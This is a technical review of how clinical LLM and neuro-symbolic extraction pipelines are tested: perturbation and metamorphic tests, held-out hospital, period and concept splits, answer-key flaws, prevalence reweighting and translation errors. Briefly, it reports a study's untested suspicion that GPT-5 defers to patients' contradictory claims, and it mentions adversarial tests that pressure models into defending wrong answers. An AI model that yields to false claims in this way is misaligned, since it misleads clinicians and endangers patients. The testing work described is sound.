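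By this definition, the rate must be zero for unedited notes. Yet the reported rate for unedited synthetic notes is 91%, and it falls to 35% when every medical term is masked. Vijayaraj interprets the fall as a sign that the classifier no longer reliably follows the LLM's diagnosis, so the published figure is probably the rate at which the two agree. If so, agreement was 71% after full-strength negation and 73% after full-strength synonym replacement. These similar results are odd, because negation reverses the meaning and synonym replacement preserves it. The LLM, the classifier or the edits could be at fault, and no clinician checked which diagnoses should have changed.

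### Relations between outputs instead of an answer key

The tests above need a correct answer for every edited case. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, does not. The tester states a relation that must hold between two outputs and then looks for pairs that violate it:

$$R_i(x,x') \Rightarrow R_o(f(x),f(x')).$$

Here $R_i$ is the relation between the two inputs, and $R_o$ is the relation that their outputs must then satisfy. For the invented pipeline, one test could require the same output for both notes if $x'$ lists the same drugs as $x$ in a different order. Another could require any alert on $x$ to remain on $x'$ if $x'$ adds a drug and changes nothing else. The second requirement holds because the rule contains no exceptions, so an extra fact can never cancel an alert. The tester can check both relations on thousands of notes without knowing which notes deserve an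 alert.

A correct pipeline can violate a relation if the reasoning behind that relation is wrong. For example, the second relation would be false if the hospital decided that patients who also take a stomach-protecting drug need no alert.

Relations based on paraphrase have the problem of the "painkiller" example. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give a similar case in which "my car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but "my vehicle has four wheels" does not. Their method, Logic-Grounded Metamorphic Testing, avoids editing the sentence directly. It starts with reasoning problems that already have a translation into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A program rewrites part of the problem according to a law that preserves its logic, and an LLM translates the result back into English. Writing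 $A$ for "takes an anticoagulant" and $N$ for "takes an NSAID", one such law is

$$\neg(A \wedge N) \equiv \neg A \vee \neg N.$$

One rewording turns "no patient may take both an anticoagulant and an NSAID" into "every patient must go without an anticoagulant or without an NSAID". The two sentences forbid the same prescriptions, so an LLM should reach the same verdict on any given prescription whichever sentence is in its prompt.

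Zhou and colleagues defined 20 relations of this kind and tested six LLMs on 3,091 pairs of general reasoning problems, none of them clinical.

| What the relation rewrites | Example | Average share of pairs with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| A formula | "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B" | 24.8% |
| The names | Meaningful words become "property P" | 33.1% |
| The premises | Reorder or repeat them | 16.3% |
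| The conclusion | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

The overall rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. GPT-5.2 answered 73% of the original problems correctly but got both versions right in only 57% of pairs. Some of the rewrites are sentences that no doctor would write, so these rates do not predict how often ordinary rewording would cause errors in a clinical system. The rates are more relevant to rule-guided generation, where the LLM reads the rules as prose, than to a solver that has the rules as formulas and draws the same conclusions from equivalent versions.

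To check for faulty translations, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 screen 360 of the reported inconsistencies. People then examined the 54 it flagged and found five false reports, about 1.4% of the 360. The true rate could be higher, because faulty translations that GPT-5.4 missed would still count as reasoning errors.

Metamorphic testing also misses consistent errors. On 16% of pairs, GPT-5.2 was wrong both times without violating the relation. The invented pipeline's rule table omits edoxaban, so a patient taking it gets no alert however the tester rewords or reorders the note. The pipeline satisfies every relation above even though the patient remains at risk.

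### When a low flip rate is misleading

If the invented pipeline's drug extractor breaks and returns an empty list for every note, the pipeline never alerts. No edit can then change its output, so its flip rate is a perfect 0%. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, report what they believe is a real model in this condition. Their framework, AI-MASLD, is named after a fatty liver disease. In advanced cirrhosis, liver enzymes in the blood can fall back to normal because few liver cells remain to leak them, and they call the equivalent in a model "pseudonormalization".

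Senior clinicians at one institution wrote 240 cases, 40 for each of six kinds of edit, which the framework calls probes. Every case has a clean version and an altered one:

- *Noise* adds 30–50% of irrelevant or repeated information.
- *Colloquial language* replaces medical terms with a patient's own words, and the model has to pick out the most urgent problem.
- *Contradiction* sets the patient's account against the clinical findings, as when a patient denies drinking but has laboratory signs of alcohol-related liver damage.
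- *Emotion* adds phrases such as "I am absolutely terrified".
- *Disordered time* tells the same events out of sequence.
- *Demographics* changes sex, age or place of residence.

All six are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the outputs, and its grades agreed well with two clinicians' grades on a sample.

The framework has three indices. Its perturbation flip rate is the share of initially correct judgments that become wrong, and it covers only the colloquial and contradiction probes. For noise, emotion and disordered time, it uses a "metabolic index",

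$$\text{MI} = \frac{\text{recall}\times\text{purity}}{\log_{10}(\text{tokens}+1)},$$

where recall is the share of the key facts that the model reports, purity is the share of its reported facts that are in the answer key, and tokens are the word fragments in its response. A counterfactual fairness index compares recall between the two versions of each demographic pair.

The table gives results for all seven models. The counts of correct contradiction judgments follow from the study's published tallies of stable, flipped and recovered cases.

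| Model | Metabolic index under noise | Flip rate on contradictions | Correct on contradictions, clean → altered (of 40) | Demographic pairs rated fair (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.98 | 27.3% | 33 → 29 | 33 |
| DeepSeek | 4.76 | 5.9% | 34 → 38 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.53 | 10.3% | 39 → 35 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.01 | 15.0% | 40 → 34 | 34 |
| Qwen-Int4 | 1.06 | 5.3% | 38 → 37 | 34 |
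| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 27.3% | 33 → 26 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B-SFT | 0.64 | 50.0% | 28 → 20 | 27 |

Qwen-Int4, the supposedly collapsed model, is a compressed version of Qwen3-32B that stores its weights at low precision. On clean cases it looked as good as the large models, with a recall of 93%. With noise, its metabolic index fell by 60%, yet its flip rate on contradictions was the lowest of the seven models. Shen and colleagues conclude that its judgments are "absent, not stable".

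The counts don't support this. Qwen-Int4 was right on 37 of the 40 altered contradiction cases, more than any other model except DeepSeek, and a model that had stopped working could not do that. The general warning is still correct, as the broken extractor shows. Testers should report accuracy on the altered cases next to the flip rate, which is easy to do and would expose the broken extractor immediately.

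The reported values of the metabolic index don't match its printed formula. Recall and purity cannot exceed 1, so the maximum score is $1/\log_{10}2 \approx 3.32$, for a perfect one-token response, but the study reports averages as high as 6.53. A constant factor missing from the formula would explain the discrepancy without changing the ratios between models. A low value would still be ambiguous, because purity falls when a model repeats irrelevant details. Qwen-Int4 may have missed the chest pain, or it may have reported it along with everything else in the note. Its recall on the noisy cases would distinguish these explanations. The study also cannot attribute the low index to compression, because it compares Qwen-Int4 with Qwen3-Max, a different model, instead of the uncompressed Qwen3-32B.

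GPT-5 changed nine correct contradiction judgments to wrong ones, including five on cases where the other three large models stayed correct. Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients, but they did not test this. GPT-5 also corrected five earlier mistakes. McNemar's test, which compares the two directions of change, gives a p-value of about 0.42 for nine against five, so the net loss could easily be due to chance.

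The finding that medical fine-tuning (further training on medical text) made Qwen3-8B less safe also calls for caution. The fine-tuned version, Qwen3-8B-SFT, was correct on 20 altered contradiction cases, compared with 26 for the original model. It also did worse on most other measures, though its index on emotional text was slightly higher. These results are a good reason to retest a model after fine-tuning, but one model and one mixture of training data cannot establish that medical fine-tuning is harmful in general.

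Some of the edits may also have changed more than intended. In the study's example of the emotion probe, the answer key includes breathlessness. The excerpt from the clean version does not mention it, but in the emotional version the patient says "I can't breathe". A model should therefore find more of the key facts in the emotional text, and the indices of DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro rose by 25% and 40% on this probe. GPT-5's index fell by 39%, so the difference between models may be real, but the apparent benefit of emotional language could partly come from the extra fact.

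The printed demographic pair is worse because it changes several things at once. One patient is a 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing sensation in his chest. The other is a 68-year-old female cleaner who complains first about itchy feet and then says that her chest felt "a bit tight". If a model reports fewer facts for her, the cause could be her sex, her age, her job or the way she described her symptoms. The published fairness scores also don't match their formula, which describes an average similarity. They equal the share of pairs in which recall differed by no more than 0.2.

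### Realistic messages and worst cases

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* asks whether such edits resemble anything that happens in a clinic. Two physicians classified 33 studies published up to September 2025. They judged 11 clearly plausible, 3 mixed and 19 implausible, and sorted the implausible ones by type of violation:

- *Intentional misrepresentation* (15 studies) requires someone to deceive the model, for instance by asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right.
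- *Workflow violation* (3 studies) uses input that no clinical process would produce. Vijayaraj's mask markers are an example.
- *Attribute mutation* (1 study) swaps a basic characteristic of the patient, such as sex.

The physicians sensibly allowed for errors. They counted wrong information that could come from a patient's faulty memory or a bad handover as plausible if the user was trying to clarify the case, but as misrepresentation if the prompt was meant to force the model to accept it. By this standard, a discharge note with the false entry "warfarin stopped" is a realistic test, and arguably one of the more important ones for a pipeline that relies on its notes.

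Other classifications are harder to accept. Safrai's 2024 test of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice is classified as intentional misrepresentation, although patients and doctors make small talk all the time. The physicians also gave each study a single verdict, so they rated Vijayaraj's work implausible because of its masks, even though it also includes synonyms, which are common in clinical notes. The figure of 11 in 33 is a fair sign that many researchers test for attacks more than for routine use, but because it counts studies, it doesn't show how many edits are unrealistic.

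The one case of attribute mutation is the MedPerturb dataset (2025), which tests how non-clinical changes to a case affect the decisions of LLMs and people. The example given for this violation is the instruction "Please swap the gender in the following text." No doctor would send that to a clinical system, but a tester can swap the gender beforehand, so that the system sees only a realistic note about a man in one run and a realistic note about a woman in another.

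Swapping the patient's sex and comparing the outputs is a sound test of fairness when sex has no bearing on the correct answer. In the invented pipeline, a man on warfarin and ibuprofen needs the same alert as a woman on the same drugs, so the pipeline has a fault if the output changes. The test would be unsound for some other questions about the same patient. For example, the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, gives women an extra point. A careless swap can also make the record inconsistent, such as by giving a woman a history of prostate cancer.

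Whether an edit has to be realistic depends on what the tester wants to know. Let $A$ be a set of edits, $q$ the frequency of each in actual use, and $y_a$ the correct answer after edit $a$. A routine-use test and a worst-case test estimate

$$E_{\text{routine}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\,[\ell(f(a(x)),y_a)], \qquad E_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in A}\ell(f(a(x)),y_a)\Big].$$

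Suppose there are five edits, and each makes the model fail on a different 10% of notes. If every note in use contains one of the five at random, the routine error rate is 10%. An attacker who can try all five on every note will succeed on 50%. A hospital that wants to know how many alerts it will miss next month needs the 10% figure, which it must measure with realistic edits. A company whose chatbot is open to the public also needs the 50% figure, since some users will try to make the chatbot fail.

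### Tests of an LLM without rules

AI-MASLD, LGMT and the studies by Joshi and colleagues and Vijayaraj all test language models without a symbolic component, so their results could overstate or understate the errors of a pipeline that contains the same model. An LLM may give a less certain diagnosis when a patient sounds frightened but still copy the drug list correctly, in which case the bleeding rule works as before. An LLM may also interpret "warfrain" correctly but pass the misspelling on to a rule table that only matches "warfarin", so the pipeline fails a test that the model alone would pass. None of the four studies can show how often either happens.

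The breast cancer study comes closer, because in two of its four conditions Seah and colleagues gave the LLM the full list of side effects that clinicians had compiled and asked it to select the relevant ones, which resembles knowledge retrieval. Precision, recall and robustness improved across the seven models. Part of the improvement comes from the test design, because the list and the correct answers come from the same reference. If a hospital's list lacked some rare side effects, the gain would probably be smaller, and the LLM might omit effects it would have named without the list.

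## Testing on hospitals, periods and concepts kept out of development

A tester can use differences that already exist instead of editing notes. In a held-out split, developers set aside every case from some hospital, period, patient group or concept, build the system without those cases, and score it on them. Unlike an edited note, a held-out case has no original to compare it with, so a lower score can have several causes.

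For the invented bleeding-alert pipeline, the four splits could look like this:

| Held out | Example | What the split is meant to isolate | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital | All notes from a second hospital | Other doctors' ways of writing and prescribing | Patients, record software, sometimes the language |
| A period | All notes written after development ended | The passage of time | Referral patterns, staff, coding rules |
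| A patient group | All patients on dialysis | Unfamiliar diseases and drug combinations | The ward and its note templates |
| A concept | All notes that mention apixaban | A drug the developers gave the LLM no examples of | Little, but the rule table may already list the drug |

Holding out a hospital changes more factors at once than holding out a period or a concept. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested 15 open-weight LLMs on pathology and radiology reports from institutes in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. The diseases and the language changed along with the institute, so a low score at one institute could reflect any of the three. The file format can also differ. The three sites in *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* each used a different record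 system, and these systems structured their text differently.

Splitting by date has the same problem. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, a study of child psychiatry consultations, the later patients came from a different mix of departments, and several of the decisions to be predicted had changed in frequency. The study therefore presents its result as a test across interrupted periods of service rather than a simple measure of how a model's performance changes over time.

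### A new hospital or a harder one

A second system, developed at the new hospital, makes the result easier to interpret. Let $S_{A\to B}$ be the score of a system developed at hospital $A$ and tested at hospital $B$. Then

$$S_{A\to A}-S_{A\to B} = (S_{A\to A}-S_{B\to B}) + (S_{B\to B}-S_{A\to B}).$$

The left side is the drop that most studies report. The first bracket on the right compares two systems that each had local training data, so it mostly reflects how hard the cases at $B$ are. The second bracket keeps the test cases fixed and changes only where the training data came from, so it measures the performance lost by moving the system.

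*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) reports all three scores for a system that flags self-harm in emergency departments. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.887 at the home hospital and 0.816 at one of two other hospitals, a drop of 0.071. A version with its final stage trained at that other hospital scored 0.824 there. This comparison attributes 0.063 of the drop to the other hospital's cases and 0.008 to moving the system, though the 0.008 is smaller than the reported uncertainty. Because only the final stage was retrained, the comparison can't detect any performance the earlier stages lost in the move.

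The system's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.985 at both hospitals. AUROC is the probability that the system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it, and it does not depend on how common the condition is. Precision does depend on this, and self-harm may simply have been less common at the second hospital.

At the third hospital, the system scored 0.884, almost as high as at its home hospital. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026) compares triage notes from these two hospitals to look for causes of a performance gap between them. Triage notes are short and written quickly, and their abbreviations vary between hospitals. The newer score of 0.884 suggests that how much such differences reduce performance depends on the system as well as the notes.

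An LLM that writes text can lose much more performance when it is moved to a new site. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) tests CELM, a model that writes reports from EEG recordings. On the same test reports, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, was 0.557 for a version trained at the site the reports came from and 0.359 for a version trained elsewhere. BERTScore, which compares meaning, fell only from 0.870 to 0.802, and the study concludes that the model kept much of the content but not the local style. That is plausible, but BERTScore tends to be high even for texts that differ considerably, so its smaller fall doesn't prove that the model kept the clinical facts.

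*Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (2026) tested three LLMs that extract facts, Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller medical models, on recognising reports of a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries. The performance of all three varied significantly between clinical sites, and the two smaller models varied most. Accuracy and specificity (the share of patients without the condition that a system correctly rules out) accounted for most of the variation, while sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that a system finds) was steadier. Some of the variation came from sites with few reports.

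An average score can hide a near-complete failure on one kind of information. In *SHIELD* (2026), a study of software that removes identifying details from notes, one model scored 0.94 on dates, 0.96 on ID numbers and 0.99 on telephone numbers when applied to another dataset, but only 0.02 on hospital names. Dates look similar across hospitals, but the names of buildings and neighbouring hospitals differ. A drug extractor that has learned one hospital's abbreviations could fail in the same way at another.

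Hospital shifts may matter less than all this suggests. *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* pooled 28 studies of radiology reports and found no significant difference in performance between the eight with external validation and the twenty without ($p = 0.36$). But these were different systems doing different tasks. Teams with strong systems may also be more willing to test them elsewhere, which would hide a drop in each system's performance at a new hospital. Scores for the same system at its original hospital and at a new one are better evidence.

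Testing on a separate patient group can distinguish models that score the same on an offline benchmark. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to sort passages from general hospital notes into categories. Both had a weighted F1 of 0.94 on 12,987 similar passages. On 227 passages from neonatal intensive care, fine-tuning improved the larger model's handling of rare categories but barely improved the smaller model's. With so few passages, the size of that difference is uncertain.

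### Later notes

When clinical data are split by date, the test set should come from a later period than the training set. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) trained and tested language models on text from different years and found that they did best on nearby years. Performance fell more when the test text came after the training text than when it came before. Testing on a random mix of years, or on older notes, will therefore tend to overstate how well a system will perform on future data.

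*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) describes a clinical test of this kind. The system reads notes for harmful side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the colon or heart. From May to July 2025, it ran silently on 884 new notes, without affecting care. Its detection F1 was 0.76, lower than in the earlier test on old notes. It matched human reviewers on the severity grade in 62% of notes and on the cause in 87%. The study attributes the decline to changes in documentation and case mix but does not separate their effects. By contrast, the self-harm system lost only 0.006 on later notes from its home hospital, so time alone does not determine the size of the loss.

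### Material the LLM may already have seen

All these splits depend on the developers controlling what data the system is trained on, but with an LLM they usually control only the last part of training. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses MIMIC-III, a widely shared collection of notes from one hospital, and warns that OpenAI may have trained both GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b on it or on works derived from it. OpenAI does not disclose either model's training data. Researchers who set aside a fifth of MIMIC-III as a test set keep it out of their own fine-tuning, but the model may already have been trained on it.

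One safeguard is to test models on cases from after their training cutoffs. *LiveMedBench* (2026) keeps collecting new cases from online medical discussions for this purpose. The 38 LLMs tested on it consistently did worse on cases from after their cutoffs, probably because they had memorised some of the older ones.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that memorisation alone explains lower accuracy on newer cases. It grouped questions by the year of the guideline behind them and found that accuracy declined roughly in a straight line, without the sharp drop at the training cutoff that memorisation should produce. The steady decline fits the study's suggestion that older guidelines appear more often in training text because more people have cited them, but newer cases could also be harder. Testers can check by running two models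 with different cutoffs on the same cases. If memorisation causes the drop, it should move with the cutoff.

The symbolic component needs its own date check. If a pharmacist updated the rule table last month, a test on notes from last year is not a forward test of the rules, even if the notes postdate the LLM's training cutoff.

### Eighteen actions for training, six for the test

The clearest example of a concept split comes from Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*. Their project, MedFollow, turns an instruction such as "MRI brain in two weeks" into an action and a number of days after the visit. The hybrid system works in four steps:

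1. BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, marks the phrases that name actions and times.
2. A second learned component links each action to its time, or to no time.
3. An ontology with a list of alternative names maps the phrase to one of 28 standard actions, so that "computed tomography" becomes "CT Scan".
4. Fixed rules turn the time phrase into days: $N$ weeks becomes $7N$ and $N$ months becomes $30N$.

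The learned part is much smaller than an LLM. The only LLMs in the study are the baselines, GPT-4o-mini without training examples and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B, which both produce the actions and dates directly.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the 2,000 notes from structured outlines, so the correct answers were known in advance. The notes cover five specialties, and each contains zero to two follow-up items plus distractors such as past procedures. Laufer and colleagues shuffled the 28 actions and assigned 18 to training, four to validation and six to the held-out test. A note could enter a set only if all its actions belonged to that set. The training set had 901 notes. The two test sets, one with familiar actions and one with held-out actions, had 259 each. About 300 notes were left out of every set, presumably because they combined actions from different groups.

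An answer counts as a correct pair only if the action and the number of days both match exactly.

| System | Actions in the test | Action F1 | Days F1 | Pair F1 | Mean error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Familiar | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.00 |
| Hybrid | Held out | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Familiar | 0.992 | 0.511 | 0.510 | 21.31 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Held out | 0.991 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 6.25 |
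| GPT-4o-mini | Familiar | 0.963 | 0.530 | 0.528 | 23.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Held out | 0.932 | 0.533 | 0.532 | 10.36 |

The hybrid's pair score was 0.011 lower on the held-out actions, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. Laufer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to errors in recognising actions, but the days score fell further, from 1.000 to 0.986. The dates were correct wherever the system produced a matching action, so it more likely missed some time phrases or failed to link them.

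This is good evidence that BioBERT can mark an action absent from its fine-tuning examples. The actions may not have been entirely new to the model, however, because it was pretrained on biomedical literature, where "colonoscopy" is an ordinary word. The random shuffle could also put one of two closely related actions, such as MRI and MRI Brain (both on the list of 28), in the training set and the other in the test set.

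The split did not test the symbolic component under shift, because all six held-out actions were still in the ontology, with their alternative names, and the date rules were the same for every action. To test the ontology, evaluators would also need to delete the six actions from it. The pipeline could then return none of them correctly, so evaluators would measure how it fails. It might pass the unknown phrase to a person, drop it silently, or map "cardiac MRI" to "MRI" and schedule the wrong scan.

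### An answer key with 30-day months

The LLMs' low scores may be due largely to how the answer key counts months, rather than to errors in calculating dates. The key's published examples give 60 days for "in approximately two months" and 300 for "ten mos", which matches the hybrid's rule of 30 days per month. The LLMs had to return a calendar date, which Laufer and colleagues converted to days. Two months after a visit on 10 March 2025 is 10 May, which is 61 days away, so an LLM that gives that date is marked wrong, while the hybrid's answer of 60 is marked right.

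| Phrase | Days under the 30-day rule | Days by the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 | 28–31 |
| Two months | 60 | 59–62 |
| Six months | 180 | 181–184 |
| Ten months | 300 | 303–306 |

A calendar-correct answer to "six months" or "ten months" can never match a figure that counts each month as 30 days. For "two months", the two match almost exclusively when the visit falls in January or February of a leap year.

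One of the study's examples of an LLM error supports this explanation. For "in approximately two months", GPT-4o-mini gave a date 304 days before the visit. That is a serious mistake, but $-304 = 61 - 365$, so the model apparently had the right day and month in the wrong year. With the year corrected, the date would still differ from the answer key by one day. Errors of a year also inflate the mean. If 6% of dates are a year off and the rest are perfect, the mean error is 22 days.

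*Reliable Extraction of Follow-Up Actions and Timelines from Clinical Notes*, an earlier draft by Laufer, Apartsin and Aperstein, used the same 2,000 notes with a different split and scored calendar dates. The pair F1 was 0.980 for the hybrid, 0.827 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.806 for LLaMA. The hybrid therefore led by 15 to 17 points, compared with 42 to 49 in the later version. The different split may account for some of the change. The explanation is also less certain for LLaMA-3, which could have learned the 30-day convention during fine-tuning if its training dates followed it. Rescoring the saved outputs by calendar date, with a tolerance of a few days, would settle whether the explanation holds. The tolerance is reasonable because a one-day delay to an MRI would not matter to a clinic.

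The hybrid's perfect date score comes partly from this agreement. When an answer key and a rule share a convention, no number of test cases can show that the convention is wrong.

### Twenty real notes

Laufer and colleagues also checked their ontology against real text. From MTSamples, a public collection of transcribed medical notes, they took the 20 that ranked highest for follow-up instructions and found 48 follow-up items. Only 19 fitted the ontology and the task. A quarter of the items were changes of medication, 17% were appointments with a specialist for no stated procedure, 13% were listed actions without a date, and 8% were referrals to specialists not on the list. (With the 19, these shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so some items probably fall into two groups.)

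The share of real cases that the symbolic component can represent is its knowledge coverage, here $\kappa = 19/48 \approx 0.40$. If the pipeline finds a share $r$ of the items it can represent, its recall over all items is

$$R = \kappa r \le \kappa \approx 0.40.$$

Even a perfect reader with perfect date rules would miss 29 of the 48 items. If it also made no false reports, its precision would be 1 and its F1 would be $2\kappa/(1+\kappa) \approx 0.57$. The score of 0.986 on held-out actions cannot reflect these misses, because every item in the synthetic notes came from the ontology.

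The exact ceiling is uncertain with only 48 items. The project's repository, *MedFollow*, by Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin, reports a wider check of 40 notes, in which 28 of 91 items (31%) fitted. MTSamples contains sample transcriptions rather than one hospital's records, and notes chosen for their many instructions may contain more unusual instructions than ordinary notes do. Still, the ceiling was far below the benchmark score in both checks.

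The same ceiling applies to an LLM that must choose from the 28 actions, as GPT-4o-mini had to. An LLM that can name any action doesn't have this limit, so it could find more items than the hybrid on real notes, though perhaps with less accurate dates. Nobody has run that comparison on these notes.

### Consecutive reports and unseen eye clinics

*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose facts from real PET/CT scan reports and a rule-based expert system to check them against medical rules. The test set was 206 consecutive reports on prostate cancer, with 26 items to extract from each.

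| | Patient eligible for a study (F1) | Cancer has returned (F1) | Correct PSA value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.63 | 0.95 | 96.6% |
| Physicians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 98.1% |
| GPT-4 with expert system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

PSA is a blood marker for prostate cancer. Physicians supplied the reference answers, and an adjudicator reviewed the disagreements without knowing their source.

Consecutive sampling prevents the testers from choosing reports that suit their rules. If the rules had lacked an important concept, some of the 206 reports would probably have exposed it, as the MTSamples notes did for MedFollow. For this disease and type of report, the result is better evidence of knowledge coverage than MedFollow's result on 2,000 synthetic notes. But a run of consecutive reports isn't a held-out hospital, and it is a held-out period only if the rules were final before anyone looked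 at the reports. With no errors in 206 reports, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, at 95% confidence, even if later reports resemble these.

In *XAI-MeD*, Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) used hospital splits to test a system that diagnoses from images and uses an LLM only to write the final explanation. To grade eye damage from diabetes, they trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four. The image network alone averaged 61.2% accuracy, the part based on expert knowledge 63.7%, and the combination 67.95%. On one dataset, though, adding the network to the knowledge-based part lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, a drop that the average alone would not reveal.

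The same framework locates the origin of epileptic seizures in brain scans. Its accuracy was 84.6% at the children's hospital in Phoenix where the team trained it and 87.5% at a centre in North Carolina, without further training. The image network's accuracy at removing noise fell from 80% in Phoenix to 70% in North Carolina. Urooj and colleagues credit the expert knowledge with making up for this drop. Reporting each part's score at the new centre makes such an explanation possible, and more studies of pipelines should do so.

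### A change in prevalence

One difference between hospitals requires no new notes to simulate. Suppose the bleeding-alert pipeline has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. With $\pi$ for the share of patients who need an alert, the positive predictive value, or share of alerts that are correct, is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

At a cardiology ward where 20% of patients need an alert, 1,000 patients produce 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of alerts are correct. At a general practice where 2% need one, the same number of patients produces 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about 16% are correct. Doctors may stop reading the alerts when most of them are false.

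A tester can get the second result from the first ward's cases by reweighting them. If $\pi$ is the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one, the weights are

$$w_{\text{alert}} = \frac{\pi'}{\pi} = \frac{0.02}{0.20} = 0.1, \qquad w_{\text{no alert}} = \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.98}{0.80} = 1.225.$$

The 180 correct alerts then count as 18 and the 80 false ones as 98, as in the general practice. The calculation takes minutes, and a hospital can repeat it for every prevalence it might meet. The calculation is less reliable when prevalence increases. Going from 2% to 20% makes each of only 20 positive cases count ten times, so one unusual patient can move the result.

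Reweighting assumes pure label shift, so it fails if anything besides the prevalence changes. If general practitioners write vaguer notes and specificity drops to 80%, there will be 196 false alerts and the PPV will be 8%, about half the reweighted estimate. This is a realistic concern because specificity was one of the measures that varied most between sites in the study of catheterization reports.

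*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* shows the assumption failing in a model that is not an LLM. The share of infections resistant to all tested antibiotics fell from 75.7% in 2020–2023 to 37.6% in 2024. Under pure label shift, the AUROC should have stayed about the same, and reweighting the old cases would have left it at 0.924. On the 2024 cases it was 0.586, close to chance. There were only 60 of those cases, but even the top of the confidence interval, 0.695, is far below 0.924, so something other than prevalence had changed.

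Testers can also reweight cases by features of the patients or notes, for example to simulate a hospital with more elderly patients. Each kind of case gets a weight equal to its share at the new hospital divided by its share in the old data. This works only if the old data include every kind of case found at the new hospital. If the hospital prescribes edoxaban and no notes in the benchmark mention it, reweighting won't reveal that the drug is missing from the rule table.

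## Errors in translating text into facts and logic

In a neuro-symbolic pipeline, a note $x$ reaches the rules only as the facts that the translation step extracts from it. With $T$ for the translation step and $R$ for the rules, the pipeline is

$$f(x) = R(T(x)).$$

If doctors start writing their notes differently, $R$ stays the same but $T(x)$ may change, and the rules then work correctly on wrong facts.

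In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed set of rules depends on its input. Their system, MedDEx, plans lung cancer treatment. An LLM fills in a list of facts from the patient's record, and rules use those facts to determine the cancer's stage and select one of nine treatment scenarios. With a small LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, the selected scenario matched the clinicians' plan in 67.0% of cases. The researchers then removed parts of the translation step one by one, until the rules had only a free-text profile and a stage predicted by the LLM. Agreement fell to 24.7% with the same rules. The reference scenarios came from a keyword search of the clinicians' plans, which may explain some of the disagreement, but both figures used the same reference.

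The style of the text may also matter. In *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, Galitsky (2026) tested several logic-based checkers that look for false claims. Their F1 scores were 0.57 to 0.81 on medical question-and-answer items, but only 0.32 to 0.39 on complaints written as patients' own stories. Galitsky attributes the lower scores to implicit symptoms and vague language, which is plausible, but he also built the complaints dataset to be as hard as possible.

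### Visible and silent failures

Some translation errors stop the pipeline, while others pass through unnoticed. The table gives examples for the invented pipeline, extended with a rule that calculates doses by weight.

| Text in the note | What the LLM writes | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "On warfarin" | A drug list without its closing bracket | Visible, because the program cannot read the list |
| "On warfarin" | Diagnoses but no drug list | Visible, if the program checks for required fields |
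| "Not on warfarin" | Takes warfarin | Silent, and may cause a false alert |
| "Weight 150 lb" | Weight 150 kg | Silent, and more than doubles a dose based on weight |

*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) explains why standard parsers and theorem provers catch only syntax errors. They accept a formula with the wrong operator or predicate because it still follows the grammar of the formal language. Researchers therefore use the accuracy of the final answer as a proxy for the accuracy of the translation, but this misses any wrong fact that doesn't change the answer.

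*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common mistranslations, including dropping a negation, confusing "all" with "some" and reversing an implication. Reversing an implication would turn "patients on warfarin need INR tests" into "patients who need INR tests are on warfarin". When a text has several sentences, the LLM can also invent a statement, leave one out or contradict another.

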